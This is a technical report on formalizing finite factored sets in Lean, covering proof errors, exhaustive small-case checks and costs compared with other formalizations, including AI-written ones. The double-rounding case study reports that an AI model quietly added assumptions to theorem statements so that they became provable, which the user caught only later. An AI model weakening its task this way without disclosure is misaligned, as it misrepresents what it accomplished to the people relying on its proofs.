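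| Proof of the product rule | Mixes by a set C that the proposition never introduces | Mix by C₀ |
| Proof that the blocks partition B | Uses a false equation between sets of mixtures | Use the identity for single elements |
| Proof of irreducibility | Applies the result on divisors of Q_E to divisors of poly_C(E) | Show first that poly_C(E) divides Q_E |
| Lemma linking orthogonality to polynomials | Says that p divides neither Q_{x∩z} nor Q_{x∩z} | The second polynomial is Q_{y∩z} |

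All of these have short repairs, and the theorem still holds. In the proof of irreducibility, C is a block, so it splits E. The product rule then gives Q_E = poly_C(E) · poly_{B∖C}(E), so any divisor of poly_C(E) also divides Q_E. The earlier error about empty intersections in the proof of weak union doesn't need fixing here, because the fundamental theorem doesn't depend on weak union.

The conventions for the empty set would take more work in the literal design. Garrabrant allows the empty set's only partition as a factor and has to define its indiscrete partition separately. The empty set also has no probability distribution. Using equivalence relations removes most of these special cases. An empty type has exactly one equivalence relation, which is both the finest and the coarsest, so no definition needs a special clause for it.

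Empty sets in poly_C(E) still need care when formalizing the proof. If E is nonempty and C is empty, deleting all variables leaves the single term 1, so poly_C(E) = 1. If E is empty, poly_C(E) = 0 for every C. The product rule requires both values. When C is empty, summing over the elements of E without removing duplicate terms would instead give the number of elements in E. A definition that collects the distinct terms before adding them handles all these cases correctly.

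### Where most of the work is likely to be

Proposition 28, which describes every divisor of Q_E, and Proposition 31, which shows that each block gives an irreducible polynomial, will probably take most of the effort. This is a judgement, since nobody has timed this proof.

Proposition 28 is easy to follow on paper because a reader can see which terms appear when two polynomials p and q with no common variable are multiplied. Mathlib stores a polynomial as a list of coefficients, one for each combination of exponents, and each coefficient of a product is a sum over all ways of splitting the exponents between the two polynomials. A formal proof has to show that when p and q share no variable, at most one term in this sum is nonzero, so the coefficient of a combined term is the coefficient from p times the coefficient from q.

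It makes sense to prove this fact once, for arbitrary polynomials, before introducing factored sets. The rest of Proposition 28 can then follow the paper proof. The last step matches the terms of the divisor p with those of poly_C(E) in both directions. It is probably the most tedious step because it combines sets of elements, sets of terms and exponents in a single argument.

Proposition 31 uses this result twice and then translates an equation between polynomials back into a statement about mixtures. It also has to meet Mathlib's definition of "irreducible". Garrabrant's proof excludes a product of two nonconstant polynomials, but Mathlib also requires that the polynomial is not a unit (an element with a multiplicative inverse). For polynomials with real coefficients, the units are the nonzero constants. This polynomial is not constant, because a block contains at least one coordinate and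 E at least one element, so some variable occurs.

It helps to keep all the polynomials in one ring, with a variable for each pair of a coordinate and one of its values. If each set C had its own ring, with only the variables for C, the type of the polynomials would depend on C. Gusakov and colleagues describe the problem with such types in graded rings, whose pieces are indexed by numbers. In Lean, the piece with index (i + j) + k doesn't automatically have the same type as the piece with index i + (j + k), so even associativity is hard to state. Separate rings for (C ∪ D) ∪ F and C ∪ (D ∪ F) would cause the same problem.

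Other parts of the proof should be short. To show that X has a history, we can choose a generating set C for X with as few coordinates as possible. If D also generates X, then so does C ∩ D, which can't have fewer coordinates than C. So C ∩ D = C, which means D contains C. This avoids an induction over all generating sets.

The proof can leave histories until later, because X and Y are orthogonal given E exactly when some set of factors C generates X given E and its complement generates Y given E. If the histories are disjoint, the history of X is such a C. Conversely, any such C contains the history of X, and its complement contains the history of Y, so the histories are disjoint. The rectangle argument for the easy direction starts from C and its complement, so it can use this condition directly. A formalization that uses this condition still needs to prove it equivalent to disjoint histories,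 since otherwise it would have changed the definition of orthogonality.

### Wrong definitions that still give theorems

Proving the fundamental theorem checks the definitions it uses better than proving most theorems does. The theorem states that a relation between histories is equivalent to a relation between probabilities. If the probabilistic side is correct and Lean accepts the proofs of both directions, then orthogonality holds for exactly the right partitions, even if the definition of history looks strange.

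Proving only one direction offers much less protection. A reader of Garrabrant's posts suggested defining generation by refinement alone, so that C generates X if elements that agree on C lie in the same part of X. Garrabrant replied that this would not generalize to partitions of subsets. In the earlier example of two equal bits, the simpler definition would make the intersection of the generating sets empty for each bit. The two bits would then count as orthogonal given their XOR, although two fair coins are dependent given their XOR.

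With this definition, the direction from orthogonality to independence is false. The converse is still true, because dropping a condition lets more sets generate a partition, which can only make histories smaller and more pairs orthogonal. So someone who formalized the converse first, because it is the harder half, could finish the proof with the wrong definition and get no warning from Lean.

The probabilistic side of the statement can contain mistakes even when both directions have been proved. If someone writes `0 < p i a` instead of `0 ≤ p i a`, the theorem remains true, because the converse only uses distributions with positive probabilities. But the easy direction no longer covers distributions with zero probabilities, such as one in which it never rains. Other changes are harmless. Without the requirement that the numbers for each coordinate add up to 1, the result is still true and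 implies the intended theorem, because both sides of the equation scale in the same way. Writing independence with conditional probabilities is also safe, because Lean defines division by 0 as 0, so the equation becomes 0 · 0 = 0 when P(z) = 0.

An error that affects both sides equally is harder to notice. Suppose the formalization defined the conditioning event separately, and a typo turned `Z.r t z` into `Z.r t t`. Every element is related to itself, so the event would always be all of Ω. Neither side would then depend on Z, and Lean would accept a proof of the unconditional theorem under the name of the conditional one. The sketch above instead uses one definition, `part`, for X, Y and Z. The same typo in `part` would make the probability equation trivially true for all X and Y, so the theorem would imply that every two partitions are orthogonal. That is false, so the proof would fail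 and expose the mistake.

The reversed order on partitions also makes it easy to mistranslate the surrounding theory. Garrabrant writes X ∨ Y for the common refinement, which is `X ⊓ Y` in Mathlib's order, while `X ⊔ Y` is a partition coarser than both. Translating ∨ as `⊔` would turn the composition property into "if X is orthogonal to Y and to W given Z, then X is orthogonal to `Y ⊔ W` given Z". This statement is true, but the assumption about W is unnecessary, because `Y ⊔ W` is coarser than Y and so its history lies inside Y's. Lean's linter may flag the unused assumption, but the kernel will accept the proof. The same mistake in the decomposition property would give a false statement. For two-bit strings, let X and Y both be the first bit and W the second. Then `Y ⊔ W` has only one part, so X is orthogonal to it, but X is not orthogonal to Y.

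## Checking every case on small sets

Checking every case on small sets can expose some wrong definitions and false lemmas, such as a lemma that fails on a four-element set, before anyone tries to formalize a proof. On a fixed finite set, a program can compute every history, decide whether any given partitions are orthogonal, and multiply out the polynomials in Lemma 3, which restates orthogonality as a polynomial identity.

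To find the history of X given E, the program goes through all pairs of elements of E for each set of factors, testing whether that set generates X given E. Thomas Kehrenberg's *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* does this by hand for two bits and a die, where a third variable is 0 if the die shows 6 and the XOR of the bits otherwise. The set has 24 elements and three factors, so a program would test 8 sets of factors on at most 576 pairs each. Kehrenberg likes that he can always check a confusing thought by going back to the elements.

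The set of two-bit strings has 15 partitions, so one can check all 15³ = 3,375 triples (X, Y, Z) and count the orthogonal ones. With the two bits as factors, the number of pairs (X, Y) that are orthogonal given Z depends only on the sizes of Z's parts.

| Parts of Z | Number of such Z | Orthogonal pairs for each |
|---|---|---|
| All four elements together | 1 | 31 |
| Three and one | 4 | 56 |
| Two and two | 3 | 74 |
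| Two, one and one | 6 | 125 |
| Four single elements | 1 | 225 |

When a four-element set is factored into two bits, there are 1,452 triples of partitions (X, Y, Z) in which X is orthogonal to Y given Z. On a part of Z with two or three elements, X and Y are orthogonal only if one of them is constant there. When Z has only one part, 31 pairs (X, Y) are orthogonal. X or Y is constant in 29 of them, and the other two are the two bits in either order. If the discrete partition is the only factor, the two bits share a history, so they are no longer orthogonal and the total drops to 1,450.

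These totals can test a formal definition. If someone defines generation by refinement alone, the mistake described in the previous section, and takes the history to be the intersection of all generating sets, the total rises to 1,875. Each of the 423 extra triples violates the polynomial identity. But this kind of test detects only false statements, so it would not flag the mistranslated composition property, which is true but weaker than intended.

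### Counting factorizations

A thorough test should also cover every factorization of the set. To count them, fix the sizes of the factors and picture a grid with those side lengths. If the set has n elements, there are n! ways to put one element in each cell. Many of these placements give the same factorization. Renaming the values along a side of length a, which can happen in a! ways, doesn't change the partition for that side. Neither does exchanging sides of equal length change the set of partitions, and b such sides have b! orders. Distinct combinations of these changes always give distinct placements. So if there are b₁ factors of size a₁, b₂ of size a₂, and so on, the number of factorizations is

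n! / ∏ⱼ (aⱼ!^{bⱼ} · bⱼ!).

The total is the sum over all ways of writing n as a product of whole numbers greater than 1, ignoring order.

- For n = 4, the sizes can be 4 or 2 × 2, which gives 1 + 24/8 = 4.
- For n = 6, they can be 6 or 3 × 2, which gives 1 + 720/12 = 61.
- For n = 8, they can be 8, 4 × 2 or 2 × 2 × 2, which gives 1 + 40,320/48 + 40,320/48 = 1 + 840 + 840 = 1,681.

All three totals match the table in Garrabrant's 2021 paper. A direct count confirms one of the 840s. Eight elements can be paired off in 105 ways, and each pairing allows 8 ways to split the elements into two halves with one element of every pair in each half.

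*The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the same formula, apart from a misprint in one symbol. The entry includes short Mathematica and PARI programs that compute the totals by an equivalent recursion. Adding one element to a set can sharply raise or lower the total. A set of 23 elements has one factorization, because 23 is prime, while a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹.

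### How fast the work grows

Only one of these factorizations needs testing for each combination of factor sizes, because relabelling the elements turns it into any other with the same sizes and preserves all the histories. Even a set of 24 elements has only seven such combinations, but the partitions are a bigger problem.

| Elements | Factorizations | Types | Partitions | Triples (X, Y, Z) | Triples of events |
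|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 3,375 | 625 |
| 6 | 61 | 2 | 203 | 8,365,427 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 1,681 | 3 | 4,140 | about 71 billion | 390,625 |

The last two columns give the number of cases for each factorization. At a million triples a second, checking 71 billion would take about 20 hours for each of the three types.

The shortcut in the last column avoids most of this work. Orthogonality given Z is a separate condition on each part E of Z. A partition of E is the common refinement of the yes-or-no questions "is the element in x?", one for each part x, so its history is the union of their histories. It's therefore enough to compare histories with the identity Q_E · Q_{x∩y} = Q_x · Q_y for all events x and y inside E. Each element is outside E, in both x and y, only in x, only in y, or in E but in neither, which gives 5ⁿ cases. The shortcut relies on this union rule, so anyone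 testing a new definition of history has to check the rule first.

Even so, the number of cases soon becomes too large to check. Four factors require a set of at least sixteen elements, and a set of sixteen has more than 10 billion partitions and about 153 billion triples of events.

### What passing the tests means

Checking every small case cannot prove a theorem about all finite factored sets, because a false claim can hold in every case checked. Kehrenberg unintentionally gives an example. He quotes the correct definition of conditional history, but later paraphrases one of its conditions. In the paraphrase, either the factors in C or the remaining factors must be enough to determine the variable one conditions on. For a single event E, this means one of the two groups must determine whether an element is in E.

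This rule gives the right answer on all his examples. It would also pass an exhaustive comparison of which pairs are orthogonal given each event, on every set of up to eight elements. The rule gives a different answer only when E restricts two separate groups of factors but allows more than one combination of values in each, with X depending on the combination in one group and Y on the combination in the other. Each group then needs at least three combinations of values, so the set has at least nine elements.

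Nine are enough. Roll two three-sided dice with faces 0, 1 and 2, and let E be the event that neither shows 2. The dice are still independent given E, and under the correct definition they are orthogonal. But neither die alone settles whether E happened, so the paraphrased rule puts both dice in both histories. (A test that compared the histories themselves would catch the error at six elements.)

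Enumeration settles a claim about one particular set. In Lean, the tactic `decide` can do this by evaluating a finite claim and producing a proof for the kernel to check. Evaluation in the kernel is slow, so for large tables an ordinary program is more practical, although its output is evidence rather than a formal proof.

A finite check can prove a general theorem if a separate argument shows that the finitely many cases cover everything. The factor-by-factor proofs of the identities for the chimera function work this way.

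### Inferring time from data

So far the factorization has been given, but Garrabrant's main application is to infer which variables come first without one. Let Ω be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. A model of Ω is a finite factored set S with a function f from S to Ω. Several elements of S may map to the same outcome, so a model can contain hidden structure. Each partition of Ω gives a partition of S through f.

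The evidence is an orthogonality database, which lists triples of partitions that must be orthogonal and triples that must not be. The database implies that X is before Y if this holds in every model that satisfies the database. Since the set S in a model can be any size, listing the factorizations of Ω doesn't determine whether the database implies that X is before Y.

In Garrabrant's two-bit example, X is the first bit, Y is the second, and V is their XOR. The database requires that X be orthogonal to V and that V not be orthogonal to itself, which means that V isn't constant. These two conditions imply that X is strictly before Y.

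*Proof.* Take any model that satisfies the database, and let H_X, H_Y and H_V be the histories of the three partitions in it. Y and V together determine X, so H_X ⊆ H_Y ∪ H_V. Since H_X and H_V share no factor, H_X ⊆ H_Y. In the same way, X and Y determine V, so H_V ⊆ H_X ∪ H_Y, and therefore H_V ⊆ H_Y. V isn't constant, so H_V contains some factor. That factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so the inclusion H_X ⊆ H_Y is strict. ∎

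The published proof has H_Y ∩ H_V where it needs H_Y ∪ H_V. As written, the line implies that H_X is both contained in H_V and disjoint from it, so H_X would be empty and the first bit would have to be constant.

To get data that fit this database, let the first bit be 1 with probability 1/4, and let the second bit be a copy of the first that is wrong with probability 1/10. The XOR is 1 exactly when the copy is wrong, and it is independent of the first bit. It isn't independent of the second bit, because the probability that the second bit is both 1 and wrong is 3/40, while the product of the separate probabilities is 3/100. The inferred order therefore puts the first bit before the second. Pearl's method can't determine the direction of the arrow between two correlated variables from their joint distribution alone, since either direction fits.

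The weak step is inferring the database from data. Dependence in the data rules out orthogonality, but independence in a single distribution may be a coincidence. If the first bit is fair, the XOR is independent of both bits. A database that lists both facts as orthogonality implies that each bit is strictly before the other, so no model satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. In that model, both bits have the same history and neither is strictly first. To infer an order, one has to assume that the observed independence reflects the structure of the world, much as Pearl's method assumes faithfulness.

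Garrabrant's other example adds a third bit that depends on the first two only through the second. He derives that the bits come in the order first, second, third. He shows that some model satisfies the database by giving one with 12 elements for the 8 outcomes. Its factors are the first bit, the XOR of the first two, and a three-valued factor that sets the third bit to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it copy the second.

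The example doesn't need that many elements. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time*, a reader proposed a model with only the 8 outcomes, in which the third factor is whether the second and third bits are equal. This model satisfies the database, although the reader first gave two of the conditional histories incorrectly. The larger model fits more distributions, because the third bit's error rate can depend on the second bit.

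In other cases a model must be larger than Ω. Suppose an observer sees two coins and, only when both land heads, a light that is red or green, so there are five outcomes. The database requires that the coins be orthogonal, that neither be constant, and that the light vary when both coins land heads. Every model must then produce all five outcomes. A five-element set has only one factor, which would be in both coins' histories, so the coins would not be orthogonal. The model therefore needs at least six elements. Six are enough, with one factor whose values are tails, heads-red and heads-green for the first coin and the light, and another factor for the second coin.

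### Decidability

Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always tell if a database implies a given temporal relation. A search through ever larger models eventually finds a counterexample if there is one, but without a bound on the size of the models, it cannot rule one out. He suggested looking for a bound that depends only on the size of Ω.

Such a bound exists, and the proof needs only two reductions.

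*Proof.* Take any model and consider the histories of all partitions of all events in Ω. Call two factors alike if they belong to exactly the same histories, and merge each group of like factors into one. Every history is a union of whole groups, so the merged model has corresponding histories with the same overlaps and inclusions. Ω has finitely many events and partitions, so the number of groups is bounded.

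Next, reduce the number of values per factor, as in the earlier argument about factors with infinitely many values. This time, keep a pair of elements for every case in which a set of factors fails to generate one of these partitions, so that all the histories stay the same. The number of kept elements, and hence the size of the new model, has a limit that can be computed from the size of Ω. ∎

(If the model is empty, all its histories are empty and there is nothing to reduce.) An algorithm can therefore check every model up to the limit, so the question is decidable. But the limit is far too large to use. For four outcomes, the argument allows 2²⁵ groups, or about 34 million factors, even counting only the histories of yes-or-no questions, which determine the rest.

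Garrabrant also asked for a fast method, and this argument doesn't provide one. None of the 15 posts on the *Finite Factored Sets* index page in May 2026 mentions decidability, model size or software in its title. A search for published code found no program that computes histories or looks for models.

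## Costs compared with other formalizations

To say what is cheapest to formalize, we need to compare it with other work, and so far we have looked only at factored sets and Cartesian frames. The obvious comparisons are with other theories in agent foundations and with d-separation, whose main theorem has the same form as the fundamental theorem. The recorded costs of AI-written proofs also matter, because AI systems now write many formal proofs.

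### Other theories in agent foundations

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a separate process proves theorems. Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced the idea in 2016, treating the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices meet the criterion for logical induction if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

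To find such prices, the algorithm combines many traders into one. Suppose that at prices p this trader orders T_φ(p) shares of each sentence φ, where a negative order is a sale, and that T_φ is continuous. Define a map that sends each price p_φ to p_φ + T_φ(p), clipped to [0, 1]. This is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it can't gain, whichever sentences are true. An algorithm can find such prices only approximately, so the proof also requires the total error to stay finite over infinitely many days.

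For logical induction, the theory of computation would be a bigger obstacle than Brouwer's theorem, which HOL Light and Isabelle have contained for years. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research papers in economics and computation. The formalizations of two papers remain incomplete because they depend on results in computational complexity that Lean's libraries don't yet have. One could first prove that suitable prices exist for any countable list of traders, which needs no theory of computation. But the interesting theorems about logical induction are that the prices learn particular patterns, and their proofs show that an efficiently computable trader would profit otherwise.

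Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and the forum user Diffractor, replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a nonnegative number. The value of a payoff function f is its worst case, the minimum of ∫f dm + b over the set. Different sets can give the same values for every f, and the theory uses separation theorems from functional analysis to match sets with value functions. Its agents face unending sequences of observations, so the measures are usually on infinite spaces. But on a finite set, a measure is a list of numbers, and most of this mathematics becomes finite-dimensional geometry. Formalizing a finite fragment might take no more work than formalizing factored sets.

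Program equilibrium concerns games whose players are programs that can read each other's code. In one version, each program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Let A and B be the statements that the two programs cooperate, and write □P for "P is provable". Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If A ∧ B is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. This gives □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □P → P also proves P. So A ∧ B is provable, and both programs cooperate.

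This proof takes only a few lines in a proof assistant that assumes the rules for □, far fewer than the proof of the fundamental theorem. The rules need justification, which usually means coding formulas and proofs as numbers and proving facts about provability inside arithmetic. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein avoided this in 2016 by representing the syntax of a small language directly as a data type in Agda, another proof assistant. They formalized several versions of Löb's theorem and applied the idea to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma.

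Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* avoids Löb's theorem. The players make binding commitments through a wrapper instead of reading each other's code, and the Lean proof assumes a truthful oracle. The games are stag hunts, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but cooperating alone is risky. With the wrapper, committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect. Each player has only two options, so the mathematics is about as elementary as that of Cartesian frames.

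Searches in late 2026 found no formalization of logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. This is only weak evidence about how hard they are to formalize, because few people have tried to formalize anything in agent foundations. Their prerequisites are better evidence, and by that measure factored sets and frames are among the easiest whole theories to formalize. Among single theorems, the one about mutual cooperation may be as easy, at least if we assume the rules for □.

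### Formalized d-separation

Several people formalized parts of the theory of d-separation in 2025 and 2026, but none of the work found for this report proves both directions of Pearl's theorem, which links d-separation to independence in every distribution that fits the graph.

The most complete treatment does not use probability. It began with Zhang's MIT master's thesis, *Formalizing Causal Models Through the Semantics of Conditional Independence* (2025). Zhang, Luo and colleagues then published the main theorem, checked in Rocq (formerly Coq), in *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026). In their models, a node's value is a function of its parents' values and a private input. To test whether u influences v given Z, they change private inputs that affect u. If this changes a node in Z, they change other inputs to restore it, and they repeat this until every node in Z has its old value.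 Roughly, u and v are separated given Z if this process can never change v. The main theorem is that this notion of separation is equivalent to d-separation.

For example, suppose that Z contains only the XOR of the two bits. Changing the first bit changes the XOR, and restoring it while keeping that change requires changing the second bit. So the bits are not separated given their XOR, which agrees with the result from their histories.

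None of this uses advanced mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues had to build a lot of graph theory first. They wrote functions that list the paths between two nodes, detect cycles and sort the nodes so that parents come before children, and proved each one correct. Joining two paths was also hard, because the joined path may visit a node twice, and a repeated node can be a common cause in one place and a common effect in another. They therefore allow only paths without repetitions and use several lemmas to cut and rejoin overlapping paths. The obvious induction on the number of changes also fails, whether one removes the first change or the last.

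Factored sets avoid most of this work because their proofs go factor by factor and don't need to join paths. But the theorem by Zhang and colleagues has no counterpart to the hard half of the fundamental theorem, which derives structure from probabilities.

*A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (Sargsyan, 2026) does use probabilities. It proves that d-separation implies independence for every finite acyclic graph, in a form that uses interventions. For ordinary conditioning on observed values, it proves this only for the three basic patterns of a chain, a common cause and a common effect. The development has more than 100 files, over 80 of them for d-separation. Sargsyan left out the converse, which would need distributions chosen to avoid accidental independence.

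Those 80 files therefore cover the direction that, for factored sets, takes little more than a calculation with rectangles. Part of the difference comes from how Sargsyan represents probability. The development uses Cubical Agda, a version of Agda in which a proof of equality can also be run as a computation. It builds finite distributions by repeated mixing, subject to a list of equations. As a result, even proving that two sums can be taken in either order needs a substantial induction. An earlier Coq formalization by Affeldt, Garrigue and Saikawa used ordinary lists of probabilities, so the library's rules for finite sums gave this fact almost immediately.

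An earlier version of Sargsyan's project also relied on a false assumption, that certain sums of weights stay within bounds. A short file derived a contradiction from it. Sargsyan removed the assumption and kept the file as a test that must now fail. While the assumption was in place, the software would have accepted a proof of any statement from it, so the number of checked files would have been little evidence that the results were correct.

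Artemova (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Backdoor Adjustment Formula*, shows what it costs to lack the link between graphs and probabilities. The formula predicts the effect of forcing a variable T to take the value t from data in which nobody forced it:

Pr(H = h | do(T = t)) = Σ_z Pr(H = h | T = t, Z = z) · Pr(Z = z).

Here "do" marks the intervention, and Z is a set of variables that blocks the misleading paths between T and H. Artemova proved the formula in Rocq for several small graphs. Her general proof assumes two statements about independence, which would follow from the graph if Rocq had the theorem that d-separation implies independence. She expects proving that theorem to take "non-negligible work". Sargsyan's Agda proof appeared a month later, but Rocq can't import it.

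Other work covers related parts of the theory. *Conditional Separation as a Binary Relation. A Coq Assisted Proof* (2021) treats separation as a relation between nodes. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) uses Lean to prove that replacing a variable's mechanism corresponds to changing the graph's arrows into that variable. Its central theorem doesn't require a finite set of variables or a graph without loops, because those assumptions matter only for evaluating the model.

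In Lean, factored sets look easier to formalize overall than d-separation. Garrabrant's proof relies on unique factorization of polynomials, which is harder than anything d-separation needs, but Lean's library already has it. One can prove the converse for d-separation by writing down a distribution that passes a random bit along an unblocked path. This is elementary, but the proof has to handle every way in which such paths can overlap. In a proof assistant without unique factorization, d-separation might be easier to formalize.

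### What AI-written formalizations have cost

Three projects from the first half of 2026 give an idea of what it costs to have AI systems write the proofs.

| Project | Subject | Lines of Lean | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalSLT | Statistical learning theory | 20,080 | A run of 61 hours 39 minutes |
| Double rounding | Rounding in computer arithmetic | More than 5,000 | Nearly two working days |
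| EconCSLib | 11 complete and 3 partial papers | 388 to 142,131 per paper | About $16,400 in tokens |

*From Agents to Axioms* describes FormalSLT, a library about how well a rule learned from examples works on new cases. It has 45 modules, 412 theorems and lemmas, and 20,080 lines. In May 2026, AI agents worked on one theorem at a time in separate copies of the project and submitted their changes. Changes were accepted only if they compiled, contained no forbidden shortcuts and passed an automatic check of the axioms behind their theorems. Of the 67 submissions, 60 were accepted. The agents wrote about 326 lines an hour if the run produced the whole library, but some of it may have existed before the run.

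Unlike proofs about factored sets, proofs in statistical learning theory need advanced probability. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean project on the subject, describes the necessary tools as "extremely undeveloped" in Lean, and contrasts the field with more self-contained ones such as algebra and number theory. A few months later, FormalSLT, another Lean project, included several of the field's standard techniques, so a gap in Lean's library may not last long.

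The mathematics of the double-rounding project is closer to that of factored sets. Rounding a number to a fine format and then to a coarser one can give a different result from rounding it once to the coarser format, and the theorems describe when the two results agree. In *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, from the University of Washington programming-languages group UW PLSE, a doctoral student recounts how he had Claude Opus 4.7 formalize eight theorems from a paper he had submitted, though he had little experience with proof assistants.

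In under an hour, the model proved the two theorems about when one number format contains another, one of them in slightly modified form. It also proved a couple of the six theorems about double rounding. After half a working day it had written nearly 2,000 lines, and only one theorem had no proof at all. But the student noticed that the model had added assumptions to some of the statements, and when he asked it to remove them, it eventually returned a counterexample. His paper had not fully defined one way of rounding. After he repaired the definition, another counterexample showed that formats with a precision of one digit needed an extra assumption. Most of the remaining time went into such corner cases. The project used more than a third of a weekly token allowance and left him "surprisingly exhausted".

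Garg's library is the largest of the three, and he gives the most detailed accounts. He used GPT 5.5 through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He didn't write any Lean, but he watched the sessions and stepped in when the model got stuck. In one case it wrote long proofs to handle a zero denominator, which the paper's assumptions already ruled out. A paper typically used about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

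At the published price per token, the project would have cost about $16,400 by early June, when the library had 13 papers and about 5 more were in progress. That is roughly $1,300 per finished paper, or $900 if the unfinished ones are included. Garg often used a faster mode that would about double the price. He paid nothing because OpenAI gave him the subscription.

OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of which include Lean proofs. It shows how much formal mathematics a laboratory can now produce, but the number of manuscripts doesn't measure the cost per theorem.

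People without such systems can also work quickly when the mathematics suits a proof assistant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that Terence Tao, Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in about three weeks in 2023. The proof was new research, but it concerns finite sets, specifically those that grow little when one adds their elements together.

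### What a line count measures

The extremes in Garg's library show how little one can infer from a line count alone. The shortest formalization, of Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on college admissions and stable marriages, has only 388 lines because Garg's agents had moved the general theory of matching into a shared part of the library that has 3,418 lines. Counting all of the shared part would make the formalization almost ten times as long. Counting none of it would attribute all of a subject's prerequisites to the first paper on that subject and none to the later ones.

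The same problem affects any estimate for factored sets, because a project can either cite unique factorization from Mathlib or prove it from scratch.

Proof style also affects the comparison. Garg calls his own code bloated and messier than what people would write. A person might reduce a proof to five lines with powerful tactics, while a model might leave it at fifty because it only had to compile. The shorter proof might have taken longer to write. It might also be harder to repair, as the fragile scripts in the HOL development of Cartesian frames suggest.

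Garg's longest formalizations suggest that the subject matters. He finds that Lean suits discrete arguments better than arguments that use continuous probability.

| Paper | Lines |
|---|---|
| Matching and incentives (Roth, 1982) | 8,890 |
| Online advertising auctions (Mehta and colleagues, 2007) | 13,480 |
| Digital auctions (Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) | 14,469 |
| Test-optional college admissions (Liu and Garg, 2021) | 125,476 |
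| Surge pricing for drivers (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2022) | 142,131 |

Much of the length of the last two comes from measure theory, such as stating that a strategy is optimal except on a set of measure zero. Factored sets would avoid this extra length because they are finite. But the papers in the table also differ in length, in how much detail their proofs give, and in how much of the shared library existed when the work began, so the tenfold gap isn't an estimate of how much measure theory adds.

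None of these projects formalized factored sets, and no two of them formalized the same theorem in different systems, or different theories in the same system, under equal conditions. The sample also includes only projects that got far enough to publish. The work they took shows that formalizing the fundamental theorem would take a manageable amount of effort, but it can't show that this would be the least work of any formalization in its field.

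### Cheap proofs and costly statements

If a model writes the proofs, it might no longer matter whether a theory is elementary or advanced. Garg's two longest formalizations support this view. Each has well over 100,000 lines, but nobody has to read most of those lines because Lean checks the proofs. He concludes that formalizing papers with substantial probability theory is now feasible, "if not easy". At around $1,000 a paper, a research group could choose what to verify by importance, even if a difficult theory costs several times as much as an easy one.

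Some limits still favour elementary theories. GPT 5.5 couldn't fill in some of the steps missing from other papers, and Garg put at least one paper aside until a stronger model becomes available. The work on factored sets also omits steps, but the ones described earlier each need only a short argument. Results that depend on a missing library also still take a lot of work, unless someone assumes them. These are limits of mid-2026 models and libraries, though, and may well disappear.

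Checking that the formal statements match the originals is a more lasting burden, and Garg calls it the key bottleneck. His 14 papers contain 293 definitions and theorem statements for a person to check. By June 2026, people had reviewed 10 of them, all in one paper, although the software shows the two versions side by side. The proofs were complete for 11 papers, but for 10 of these no person had recorded checking that the theorems were the right ones.

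Part of the problem is that the reader has to understand Lean. Garg gives the example of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given current beliefs. The formal definition is only a few lines long, but he says he can't easily tell whether it is correct. A short statement can also rely on definitions elsewhere. To trust a theorem that a function is convex, for example, someone also has to check the library's definition of "convex".

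Models can do some of the checking. In Garg's project, one model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. For the 293 statements, this process reported 290 matches, two mismatches and one uncertain result. It is much faster than human review, but Garg warns that the checking models may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statements. With so few human reviews, nobody knows how often a reported match is wrong.

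Automatic checks of axioms don't solve this problem. They would have caught Sargsyan's false assumption, which was an axiom of the whole development, but not the assumptions that Claude added to the theorems about rounding, because an assumption inside a theorem is part of its statement. The main case study in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* has a related problem, because some of its corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has shown to be satisfiable. The project labels these corollaries accordingly, but the software would have accepted them without the label.

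Statements in elementary theories are still easier to write and test, even if their proofs no longer take much less effort. The Lean statement of the fundamental theorem sketched earlier takes about 20 lines, and anyone can test its definitions by counting orthogonal triples on the two-bit strings. A faithful statement about logical induction would have to define efficient traders, a process that proves theorems, and profits over infinitely many days. A program could test parts of these definitions, but it couldn't list all the traders.

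An elementary definition can still be wrong. The definitions in the paper on rounding use little more than integers and powers of two, yet they failed in corner cases that their author had missed. A similar mistake is easy to make when defining generation in a factored set, by leaving out the condition on mixtures. A reader who knows the theory can find such a mistake in 20 lines, but only if they know where to look.
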